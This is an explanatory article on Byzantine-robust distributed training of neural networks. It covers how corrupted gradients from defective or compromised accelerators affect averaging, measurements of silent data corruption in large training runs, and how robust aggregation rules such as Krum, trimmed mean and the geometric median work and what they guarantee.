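# Byzantine-robust distributed training when some accelerators return corrupted gradients

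## Distributed training and the problem of an untrustworthy worker

Byzantine-robust distributed training is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many machines when some of them may return wrong results. The standard procedure averages the machines' results, so even one bad result can shift the average by any amount. Robust methods replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which bounds how far a limited number of bad results can shift the output.

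### Gradients and averaging

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. If a parameter's slope is 0.4, raising that parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.004, so training should lower the parameter.

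*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book on training language models, divides a training step into a forward pass, which runs inputs through the model to get its outputs, a backward pass, which computes the gradient, and an optimizer step, which uses the gradient to change the parameters. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest scheme, the optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

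xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · gₜ

Here xₜ is the parameters at step t, gₜ is the gradient, and γ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The method is "stochastic" because each step uses a random batch of data instead of the whole training set, so gₜ is an estimate of the true gradient. For recent language models, a batch typically holds 4 to 60 million tokens (word fragments).

Data parallelism divides that batch. Each of n model replicas, meaning complete copies of the model in training, processes its own share of the data and arrives at its own gradient, V₁ to Vₙ. The replicas then average:

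gₜ = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

When each replica processes an equal share of the batch, the average of their gradients is the gradient over the whole batch, so training on n replicas gives the same result as training on one large machine, apart from rounding. The chips compute this average using all-reduce, which sums their gradients and gives every chip the total. Every replica then makes the same update, so the copies stay identical, but an error in one chip's gradient also reaches every replica within a single step.

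Engineers have heavily optimized all-reduce for speed. Most systems start summing the gradients of the last layers while the backward pass is still working through the earlier ones. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA training software in which network switches can do some of the adding, so individual workers' gradients are summed before any one machine holds them all. A robust rule needs those gradients separately, and this requirement causes much of its overhead on a real cluster.

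### Splitting one model over many chips

A large model does not fit on one chip. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* puts the parameters, gradients and optimizer state of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 1,120 gigabytes, while an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore also split each replica across several chips.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrix operations inside one layer across several chips. The chips must exchange partial results in every layer, so engineers usually keep these chips within one server, where the links are fastest.

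Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass activations (the layers' intermediate outputs) forward and gradients back. Small slices of the batch follow one another through the stages so that later chips do not sit idle while earlier ones work.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. The experts are on different chips, so tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and back.

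Large runs combine these. Llama 3 405B trained on 16,384 GPUs with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism together, plus a further split along the length of the text, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, recount. The combination matters for the word "worker", which in the theory of robust training means the unit that submits one gradient to the aggregation. In large-scale training that unit is a whole model replica, usually many chips. (Usage varies: in the internet-based system of Avraham and colleagues a worker holds a single pipeline stage.)

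A cluster can have far fewer model replicas than chips. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on 512 GPUs with 8 pipeline stages and 8-way expert parallelism. One complete copy of that model takes 8 × 8 = 64 GPUs, so the cluster has room for eight copies. Layers outside the experts may exist in more copies, but a robust rule that compares whole replicas would have eight gradients to compare, not 512.

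### The Byzantine worker

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals must all agree on the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Before the problem had this name, Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already shown in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that it takes four processors to tolerate one faulty one, not three as was generally assumed.

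With ordinary messages, the Byzantine generals can succeed only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal, because a traitor can tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". Most work on robust training avoids this difficulty by assuming that every worker sends one vector to a single trusted server, which combines them. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) shows how to run such an algorithm without the server, among machines that all communicate with one another, but its construction requires that fewer than a third of the machines be faulty. A GPU cluster running all-reduce has no trusted server, so guarantees that assume one apply only if someone adds a server or an equivalent.

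A Byzantine worker is one that may send any values at all, whether through a defect or by design. The total number of workers is usually written n and the number of Byzantine workers f; the others are honest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) uses a nearly worst-case model, in which Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and the gradients the honest workers are sending, and can coordinate. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) also lets the set of faulty workers change from one step to the next, which defeats any scheme that identifies them once and then ignores them.

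The Byzantine model assumes worse faults than most real ones, so a guarantee proved in it also covers every milder case, including faults that nobody thought of. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers but learns nothing. A useful aggregation rule must therefore also keep its output close to the average of the honest gradients.

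### One bad worker controls an average

Blanchard and colleagues proved in a few lines that averaging fails this test completely. Take any rule that is a weighted sum of the gradients,

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

with no weight equal to zero. The mean is the case in which every weight is 1/n. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector that an attacker would like the rule to return. The worker sends

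Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Substituting this into the sum cancels the honest terms and leaves F = U. Changing the weights does not help unless the Byzantine worker's weight becomes zero, which would require the server to identify that worker.

An example with two workers and one parameter shows how a Byzantine worker can reverse an update. The honest worker computes a gradient of 0.4. The attacker wants the average to be −0.4, so the Byzantine worker sends 2 × (−0.4) − 0.4 = −1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter goes up by 0.04 when it should have gone down by 0.04, and the loss rises.

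The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other gradients in advance, which is a strong assumption. But an attacker who only wants to wreck the run doesn't need to know them, because a large enough vector in any direction will swamp the rest. If 99 of 100 workers honestly report 0.4, the last must send −79.6 to turn the average into −0.4. Anybody looking at the individual gradients would notice that value, but averaging doesn't check for outliers. Clipping the averaged gradient to a maximum length, a common precaution, shortens the step but doesn't correct the direction the attacker set. Yin and colleagues found that a few machines can also do significant damage by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect.

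### Why the honest workers must be a majority

A better rule would not have helped in the two-worker example, because a server that receives only 0.4 and −1.2 cannot determine which gradient is honest. If a second honest worker reports 0.5, the middle value, or median, lies between 0.4 and 0.5 whatever the Byzantine worker sends. The median is the simplest robust rule, and Lamport and colleagues had already named it as one way for the generals to combine their reports.

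The same reasoning gives a general limit, and *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) contains a short version of the argument. Suppose half the workers report −1 and the other half report +1. The right answer is −1 if the first half is honest and +1 if the second half is, but the rule receives the same inputs in both cases. No number is within ½ of both −1 and +1, so no rule can guarantee an output within ½ of the right answer in both cases. Randomizing the rule does not help. If its output were within ½ of the right answer with probability at least two-thirds in each case, it would have to be within ½ of both −1 and +1 with probability at least one-third, which is impossible.

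If f of the n workers are Byzantine, no aggregation rule can give a useful guarantee once f reaches n/2. This fraction, one half, is called the breakdown point, so the standard assumption is an honest majority, f < n/2.

Protection weakens well before half the workers are Byzantine. Honest gradients differ because the workers process different data, and this variation, called gradient noise, makes a bad gradient harder to detect. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) measure an aggregation rule by the worst-case ratio of two quantities. The first is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, and the second is the mean squared spread of the honest gradients around that average. For every robust rule, this worst-case ratio is at least f/(n − 2f), where f of the n workers are Byzantine. With 100 workers, this lower bound is 0.125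 when 10 are Byzantine, 2 when 40 are, and 24.5 when 49 are.

Robust training can perform worse in practice than in theory. In an experiment reported in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), ten honest workers each held images of a different handwritten digit, and training broke down with fewer than a quarter of all the workers Byzantine. That set-up is extreme. Replicas in a data centre normally draw from one shuffled dataset, so their gradients should differ much less. The experiment is therefore more relevant to training across hospitals or phones than to training on a GPU cluster.

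If every worker processed the same data, honest gradients would match and the server could identify the correct one by majority vote. But, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, repeating all the work on every machine defeats the purpose of distributing it. The argument that most workers must be honest also assumes that the server has only the n vectors it receives, so outside evidence could get around that limit. One source is clean data kept at the server, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) treats methods that score each worker against such data as a separate class. Another is recomputing a worker's result on trusted hardware.

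### Where corrupted gradients come from

The mathematics is the same for all Byzantine workers, but the cause of the errors matters to anyone running a cluster because it determines how large f is likely to be and whether the errors are deliberate.

Random defects are the mildest case. Hardware often fails at this scale. According to Avraham and colleagues, the Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from GPU or memory faults. Those failures stopped the run, but in silent data corruption (SDC), hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error, so training continues with the bad value included in the gradient sum. A defective chip does not adapt its errors to the aggregation rule, and defects in different chips should be largely independent, so the Byzantine model overstates the danger from each defective chip.

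A small fraction of defective chips can produce a large fraction of bad workers, because n and f in the theorems count replicas, and one bad chip can spoil the gradient of its whole replica. If 1% of chips were defective, independently of one another, about 47% of 64-chip replicas would contain at least one. At 1.1%, more than half of the replicas would contain one on average, and the honest majority would be lost. These estimates are pessimistic, since real defects may appear only intermittently.

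An intruder or insider may take control of one server, and therefore one worker. Only one worker is then corrupted (f = 1), but the attacker can choose its gradients to exploit the aggregation rule in use. Robust aggregation was designed for this kind of attacker, and the open question is how much harm the attacker can do with gradients that look ordinary.

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip made during design, fabrication or packaging. A trojan in one chip is much like the compromised server, but a trojan in every chip of a production line is a common-mode fault, which all copies of a component share and show in the same way. In that case f may equal n, which leaves no honest majority, and the argument about −1 and +1 rules out any guarantee based on comparing workers with one another.

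The theory leaves an operator with three practical questions. The first is whether the rules scale. Xie and colleagues worked with 25 workers and small images, while Fan and colleagues trained a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, and a rule that is efficient and accurate in the first setting may be neither in the second. It is also not obvious that a rule for combining whole gradients protects the traffic inside a replica, where chips exchange activations, partial sums and tokens, often with no second copy to compare them with. The hardest question is whether robust aggregation is of any use against a shared trojan, when the chips that should outvote the bad ones came from the same fab and may carry it too.

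## What defective chips do to gradients

Several companies have measured how often defective chips make errors and how large those errors get, using both faulty hardware from data centres and simulated faults. Most of the defective machines changed gradients only slightly, but some simulated faults enlarged them by many orders of magnitude.

### How common silent corruption is

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to SDC in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every nine days. They also report Google's estimate that an SDC event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

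*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a larger recurring job, on about 32,000 GPUs, in which 37 unexpected interruptions (5.5% of the total) were classified as "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption". The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server had eight GPUs, that would mean one interruption in this category roughly every two days, about twice the Llama 3 rate per GPU. But the category also includes NaN errors ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero), which software can cause too.

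These figures include only events that somebody noticed. Another approach is to count defective chips. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, put the number of chips that cause SDC at around 1,000 per million, using data from four generations of computing platforms in Google's fleet. They treat their counts as a lower bound because system-level tests are not thorough enough to find every such chip.

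If GPUs have the same defect rate, a cluster of 16,384 would contain about 16 bad ones. About 6% of 64-chip replicas would then include at least one, and the share would reach half only if each replica had about 700 chips. Most defective chips return correct results most of the time, so the share of replicas with a wrong gradient at any one step should be much smaller. Independent defects at this rate are therefore unlikely to leave a cluster without an honest majority of replicas unless the replicas are very large.

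### Fifteen defective machines

Ma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on gradients. They obtained 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's SDC tests. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail after being used for training.

Ma and colleagues paired each defective node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data. Two such runs usually drift apart even on good hardware, because chips may add numbers in different orders and round differently. To prevent this, the researchers used a compiler that fixes the order of instructions. They confirmed that healthy nodes then produced identical results, so any difference between paired nodes had to come from the defect.

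Errors build up as training continues, so the researchers made the comparison at three levels.

**Single computations.** Each layer of a language model consists mainly of an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After each block, the researchers compared the defective node's output with the healthy node's, then replaced it with the healthy output. Twelve of the 15 nodes produced wrong values in this test. On the worst node, about 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks in the forward pass were wrong, but on 11 nodes fewer than one in 100,000 were. The errors came in bursts, and at the worst moment on one node, the wrong attention values were off by an average of more than 100 times the correct value.

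**Whole gradients.** Next, the researchers let each defective node compute a complete gradient without correction, for a model of about 8 billion parameters. They compared it with the healthy gradient and then copied the healthy node's parameters across, so that both nodes started the next step from the same point. Their measure was

error = ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where g is the healthy node's gradient, g′ is the defective node's, and ‖·‖ is the length (norm) of a vector. In the worst step on the worst node, the error was 5.1%. Twelve of the 15 nodes never exceeded 2%. If one of eight replicas had a 5.1% error, the average gradient would change by only about 0.6% of a typical replica's gradient norm.

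Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps without correcting them. The training loss was nearly identical on healthy and defective nodes, but their weights moved steadily apart. One node made no errors until about step 450, after which its weights quickly diverged as well. The weights drifted at similar rates on most nodes, even though some made far more errors than others. They infer that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate.

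Drift alone is therefore weak evidence of damage. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, defective hardware changed its answers no more than reshuffling the training data did. On one task, however, several nodes produced sudden spikes in the loss. Most of those runs recovered, but on Node 6 a spike near the end of training left the model with zero accuracy, compared with 90.8% on healthy hardware.

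In the earlier pre-training test, Node 6's worst gradient error was only 0.4%, less than a tenth of the error on Node 11, yet Node 11's fine-tuned models performed normally. The size of a node's errors in one job seems to be a poor predictor of the harm it will do in another.

The experiment probably understates how often these nodes fail, because comparing results slows a node down and lighter use triggers fewer errors. Node 14 rarely produced errors when the researchers checked every block, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they checked only once per step. The pre-training runs were also short, and none produced the loss spikes that occur in longer runs.

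### Ageing, input data and missed defects

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's production clusters. A quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% around one year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. The vendor's analysis pointed to electrical resistance that shifts gradually under heavy use.

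Zheng and colleagues describe defective GPUs as rare and independent of one another, which suits robust aggregation. Ageing weakens that independence somewhat, because GPUs installed together grow old together. An operator who estimates f from a new cluster's first months could set it too low.

Whether a defect shows up also depends on the calculation. One GPU returned wrong results only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. The researchers tested four GPUs on matrix multiplication in several number formats. All four failed in at least one high-precision format but were correct in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit formats common in training. When they repeated the workloads that had exposed each defect, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions.

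This explains why standard tests perform badly. Three existing offline tests found only 20%, 30% and 37.5% of the defective GPUs. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal on the defective devices.

The errors also varied in size. In the same matrix-multiplication test, one GPU's results were off by less than 0.001 and another's by as much as tens of thousands. Some defects never reached the gradient. In one mixture-of-experts job, a GPU corrupted the calculation that allocates space for each expert's tokens, and the program crashed. Robust aggregation cannot help with such a failure because the replica never submits a gradient.

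In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). The first two had loss spikes, the next two ran cleanly, and at least four later runs had spikes at different steps. A software bug would normally cause failures at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected hardware.

Both collections of faulty hardware contain only machines that somebody caught. Defects that are rarer or subtler than these are probably underrepresented.

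### Which bits go wrong

Researchers cannot choose where a real defect occurs, so several groups have injected artificial faults. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained small language models on a single GPU and flipped selected bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. They restored each input afterwards so that only the chosen calculation was wrong.

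The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. A BF16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale as a power of two, and seven mantissa bits that set its digits. Flipping a mantissa bit changes an ordinary value by at most half. Flipping exponent bit j (counting from zero) from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by

2^(2^j)

provided the result is still finite. Take a gradient value of about one millionth. Its exponent bit 4 is 0, and flipping that bit multiplies the value by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which turns it into about 0.06.

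In the experiments, only bit flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. The gradient norm was normally about 2. Faults in the forward pass left it near that level, but some faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and occasionally to infinity.

Without gradient clipping, one corrupted gradient could make the optimizer's running average of squared gradients infinite. The optimizer divides by the square root of that average, so the updates shrank to zero and training stalled. With clipping, training continued, but the loss still spiked.

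Clipping also fails when the gradient norm is infinite, because the clipping formula then multiplies the gradient by zero and discards the whole step. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in data-parallel training, one replica's infinite gradient could waste the work of every replica. A robust rule applied before clipping could drop the bad replica's gradient and keep the rest.

The final loss depended heavily on how often faults occurred. For the smallest model, it was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with one every ten steps, and 4.33 with one every hundred. One fault per thousand steps had no measurable effect. Even that rate is far above what operators report, and the researchers describe the tests as stress tests.

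Exponent flips do the most damage in these tests, but they may be uncommon in real hardware. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates. They fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1 to imitate a permanent defect, and ran 63 small test programs. The simulations took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 600 million wrong values.

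About half of those values (50.68%) were zeros. Only 1.01% were NaN or infinite, which software checks can easily catch. The remaining 48.31% were ordinary-looking numbers with some bits flipped, most often the low-order bits, which matter least, and least often the exponent bits. Several bits were usually wrong at once, so the single-bit faults used in many injection studies are not typical.

Zeros are hard for a robust rule to detect because, for many parameters, some honest replicas compute a positive slope and others a negative one, which puts zero well inside the honest range. If one of eight replicas returned only zeros, the average would shrink by about an eighth, and a rule that filters out extreme values might not flag that replica.

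The share of zeros may be lower in real training, though. The test programs started with zeros in their output memory, so a skipped calculation left a zero. A training program reuses memory, so a skipped calculation could leave an old value instead.

### Where the fault enters the calculation

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) followed permanent faults through complete training runs. Across 7,664 runs, it injected error patterns from simulations of NVIDIA's H100 GPU into one GPU of a 16-GPU data-parallel job. The runs trained two GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and the fault was active in between 0.1% and 100% of steps.

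Between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on the model and number format, finished with a perplexity within 1% of normal. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Number format | Within 1% of normal | More than 1% off | Crashed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

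Training in the eight-bit format, FP8, crashed most often but almost never produced a silently degraded model. Operators may prefer this because a crash is easy to notice.

Faults in 1% of steps or fewer had no clear effect on perplexity. More frequent faults did little harm in the typical run but could raise perplexity sharply in the worst runs. With FP16 and a fault at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, against 28.54 without faults, but the 95th percentile was 192.4. Perplexity also did not reflect all of the damage, since some models with near-normal perplexity scored lower on two language tests.

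Where a fault occurred predicted the outcome better than whether the software checked for NaN. Faults in weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs divided the error by 16. At comparable fault rates, faults in activations, or in the gradients that one layer passes back to the layer before it, crashed about 60% of runs.

Tyagi and colleagues explain this by saying that such faults act before the GPUs communicate, so averaging does not dilute them. That can only be part of the explanation, because in purely data-parallel training a bad activation reaches the other replicas only through the faulty replica's gradient, which averaging also divides by 16. More likely, later calculations spread and enlarge the error before averaging begins. Averaging also cannot dilute a NaN, since any sum that includes one is NaN. In both cases, the faulty replica would often submit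 a gradient that a robust rule could recognise as bad.

Some harmful faults are harder to see. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) compares faults in different parts of the attention and feed-forward blocks. In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares queries with keys to set each token's weight, then combines the values using those weights.

The researchers trained two models, with 124 million and 135 million parameters. In 1% of steps, they corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one component on one replica by flipping four random bits in each. They recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end.

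In the forward pass, faults in the values and the feed-forward block caused large jumps in the loss that later faded. Faults in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but left the largest lasting increase. This is because attention converts its scores into weights between 0 and 1, which hides the size of the original error, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens and later updates build on that mistake. In the backward pass, faults did similar damage almost everywhere.

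The ranking of components is more convincing than the amount of damage. Four random flips in a 16-bit BF16 number hit at least one exponent bit about 96% of the time, but Tung and colleagues found that simulated defects affected exponent bits least. The ranking held for both models, and in the 135-million-parameter model it also held at a tenth of the fault rate and in a different layer. Xia and colleagues measured the loss but did not compare the faulty replica's gradient with the other replicas' gradients, so it is still unknown whether a robust rule would catch a query or key fault.

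### Which errors a robust rule would remove

None of these experiments used a robust aggregation rule, so we have to infer the likely effect of one from the sizes of the errors. A rule that compares whole gradients can reject a gradient only if it is unusually far from the others.

Suppose gradient noise makes each honest gradient differ from the true gradient by 50% of the true gradient's norm. Now add a 5% hardware error to one of them. In a space with billions of dimensions, an unrelated error is almost at right angles to the gradient noise, so the total distance becomes

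√(0.50² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.502

The defective replica is only about 0.5% farther away than the honest ones, which gives the rule no good basis for rejecting it. If the honest gradients differed by only 10%, the defective replica's distance would be about 0.112 instead of 0.10, which is still hard to distinguish from normal variation. Actual gradient noise depends on the model and batch size, but errors like most of those Ma and colleagues measured would probably stay in the average.

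A rule that treats each parameter separately might do better in some cases. In a gradient with 8 billion entries, a typical entry is about 1/89,000 of the total norm. If a 5% error fell entirely on one parameter, it would be about 4,500 times the size of a typical entry, and taking the median for that parameter would discard it. If the same error were spread evenly over all parameters, it would be too small to distinguish from noise. Ma and colleagues report the total size of the gradient errors but not how they were distributed across parameters, so their results do not show which case is more common.

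Large errors are much easier to detect. A gradient with a norm of 10,000 is obvious when the others have a norm of 2. Dropping it also removes its direction, which clipping would keep. Among ordinary defects, robust aggregation should help most with these large errors. It would still need an explicit check for NaN, because a NaN is neither larger nor smaller than any number and can disrupt a rule that sorts values. Many systems already have that check, so robust aggregation mainly adds protection against errors that are large but finite.

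Small errors left in the average are usually tolerable, judging by how many runs finished normally. But those success rates are weak evidence about sabotage, because the faults arose by accident or researchers sampled them at random, and an attacker could look for the few faults that do lasting harm.

An attacker could make small errors add up by pointing them all in the same direction. If one of eight replicas has a 5% error, the average shifts by about 0.6% of the gradient norm at each step. Over 10,000 equal steps, errors in the same direction would add up to 10,000 times that shift, while errors in random directions would partly cancel and add up to about 100 times. A permanent defect can also have a consistent bias, but nobody has chosen its direction to cause harm.

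The test results also suggest that standard tests could miss hardware trojans. Each standard test that Zheng and colleagues tried missed more than 60% of defects, even though nobody had designed those defects to escape detection. A trojan's designer could study the tests in advance and make sure the chip passed them.

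## How Krum, trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median work

Some robust rules compare the workers one parameter at a time, while others measure the distance between whole gradients. To compare the two approaches, suppose seven workers report the slope for a single parameter. Five are honest and report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.14. The other two are Byzantine and report 50 and 60, so n = 7 and f = 2. The average of all seven values is 16.5, more than 14 times the honest mean.

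### One parameter at a time

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. If Vᵢ[k] is worker i's slope for parameter k, the rule returns

F[k] = median(V₁[k], …, Vₙ[k])

In the example, the median is 1.3, the fourth of the seven sorted values. It would be the same if the Byzantine workers had sent 5,000 instead of 50. As long as f is less than n/2, the median lies between two honest values, because there are too few Byzantine values to fill either half of the list. Byzantine workers can still shift the median a little. Here, their two high values moved it up one place, from 1.1, the median of the five honest values, to 1.3.

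The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the t lowest and the t highest, and averages the n − 2t that remain. With t = 2, this leaves 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4, which average 1.27. The result is above the mean of the honest values because the rule also dropped two of them, 0.9 and 1.0.

The operator must choose a t of at least f, because all the Byzantine values may be at the same end. With t = 1, the value 50 is kept and the result is 10.96. A larger t is safer but discards more honest data, and with t = 3 only the median is left.

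Trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median require little compute. For each of the d parameters, the server sorts n numbers, which takes on the order of n log n operations. *Phocas* (2018) reports that trimmed-mean rules run in nearly linear time, the same order as averaging.

*Phocas* also relaxes the usual assumption about which workers are bad, requiring only that correct values outnumber Byzantine ones for each parameter. Suppose each of seven workers has one corrupted entry, each in a different place. A rule that selects whole gradients would have no fully correct one to select, but the median works because every parameter still has at least six correct values. Scattered hardware errors could produce this pattern.

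### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one worker's whole gradient. Selecting the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would tolerate one Byzantine worker but not two. In the example, one attacker could send 60 and the other 10.95, which would then be the average of all seven values. The average minimises the total squared distance, so this method would select 10.95.

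Krum avoids this by ignoring distant gradients. For each worker i, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other gradients:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 nearest j

It then returns the gradient with the lowest score. Here each score uses 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours.

| Value | Three nearest values | Score |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.11 |
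| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.09 |
| 1.3 | 1.4, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 60, 1.4, 1.3 | 4,834 |
| 60 | 50, 1.4, 1.3 | 6,980 |

Krum returns 1.1. It scores each value by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. The two Byzantine values are fairly close to each other, but at least two of the three neighbours of each must be honest values, which are far away.

Krum requires n > 2f + 2 because its proof relies on every score including at least one honest neighbour. Each score is computed from a gradient's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, of which at most f are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. Krum can still select a Byzantine gradient, but only if its score is no higher than any honest worker's, so it must be close to honest gradients.

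Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of workers. Blanchard and colleagues give its time complexity as O(n²(d + log n)) for n workers and d parameters, mostly from computing the distance between every pair of workers' gradients. Eight workers make 28 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. This excludes the communication needed to send the gradients to a server for comparison.

Krum discards all but one worker's gradient. Multi-Krum instead averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. With m = 5 in the example, it averages the five honest values and returns 1.14. Blanchard and colleagues first described a slower version that runs Krum, removes the winner and repeats. It requires n − m > 2f + 2, which the seven-worker example cannot satisfy, and it multiplies the computation by m. They left open whether scoring every gradient once and taking the best m would be equally safe. That simpler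 version is now the standard definition of Multi-Krum.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes the scoring so that each candidate's score excludes only its f farthest gradients. This version works whenever f < n/2. With eight replicas, it can tolerate three Byzantine replicas instead of two.

With more than one parameter, the coordinate-wise median can return a vector that no worker sent, whereas Krum always returns one of the submitted gradients. Suppose three honest workers report (1, 0), two honest workers report (0, 2), and two Byzantine workers report (3, 1). Krum gives (1, 0) a score of 5 and the others a score of 10, so it returns (1, 0), which an honest worker computed. The median of each coordinate is 1, so the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), and its second entry comes from the Byzantine workers.

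The median is still closer to the honest mean of (0.6, 0.8), because Krum ignores the second honest group. But combining entries from different workers can stall training. If equal numbers of honest workers return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), even though none of the slopes is negative and the average would make progress on all three parameters.

### Geometric median and Bulyan

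The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients:

F = the v that minimises ‖v − V₁‖ + … + ‖v − Vₙ‖

Squaring the distances would give the ordinary average. Without the square, every gradient pulls on the result with the same strength at any distance, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a huge vector. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 1.3 in the example. In the two-parameter case it is (1, 0), because the three workers at that point outweigh the combined pull of the other four.

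The geometric median has no simple formula in general. Software usually approximates it by repeatedly taking a weighted average that gives less weight to gradients far from the current estimate. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) used three rounds. Each round requires roughly the work of computing n distances and one average.

Distance-based rules have a weakness in high dimensions. If honest gradients vary around their mean with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, two of them are typically σ√(2d) apart. An attacker could send the honest mean with an error of σ√d added to one parameter, and this vector would be no farther from the honest gradients than they are from one another. With a billion parameters, that error could be more than 30,000 times σ.

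Bulyan addresses this by adding a coordinate-wise step. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version that applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 gradients. It then takes their coordinate-wise median and averages the n − 4f − 2 gradients closest to it. With 100 workers and f = 10, it selects 78 gradients and averages 58.

Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating two Byzantine workers takes at least eleven workers, more than the seven in the example. A cluster with eight replicas could protect against only one Byzantine worker. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) studies Bulyan on top of Multi-Krum, which keeps more of the honest workers' gradients than Krum does. It puts Multi-Krum's speed at about (n − f)/n that of plain averaging, or 90% with 100 workers and f = 10.

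### What the proofs guarantee

The original guarantee for Krum concerns direction. Blanchard and colleagues proved that its output points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, provided that

η · (gradient noise) < (norm of the true gradient)

where the noise is the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, and

η = √( 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )

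This condition is hard to meet. With seven workers and f = 2, η is about 7.3, so the noise must be less than 14% of the gradient norm. In the example it is about 16%, so the theorem does not apply, even though Krum did well. With 100 workers and f = 10, the limit is below 5%. If the noise in such a cluster were 50% of the gradient norm, each worker would need more than 100 times as much data to get under that limit, because noise falls with the square root of the batch size.

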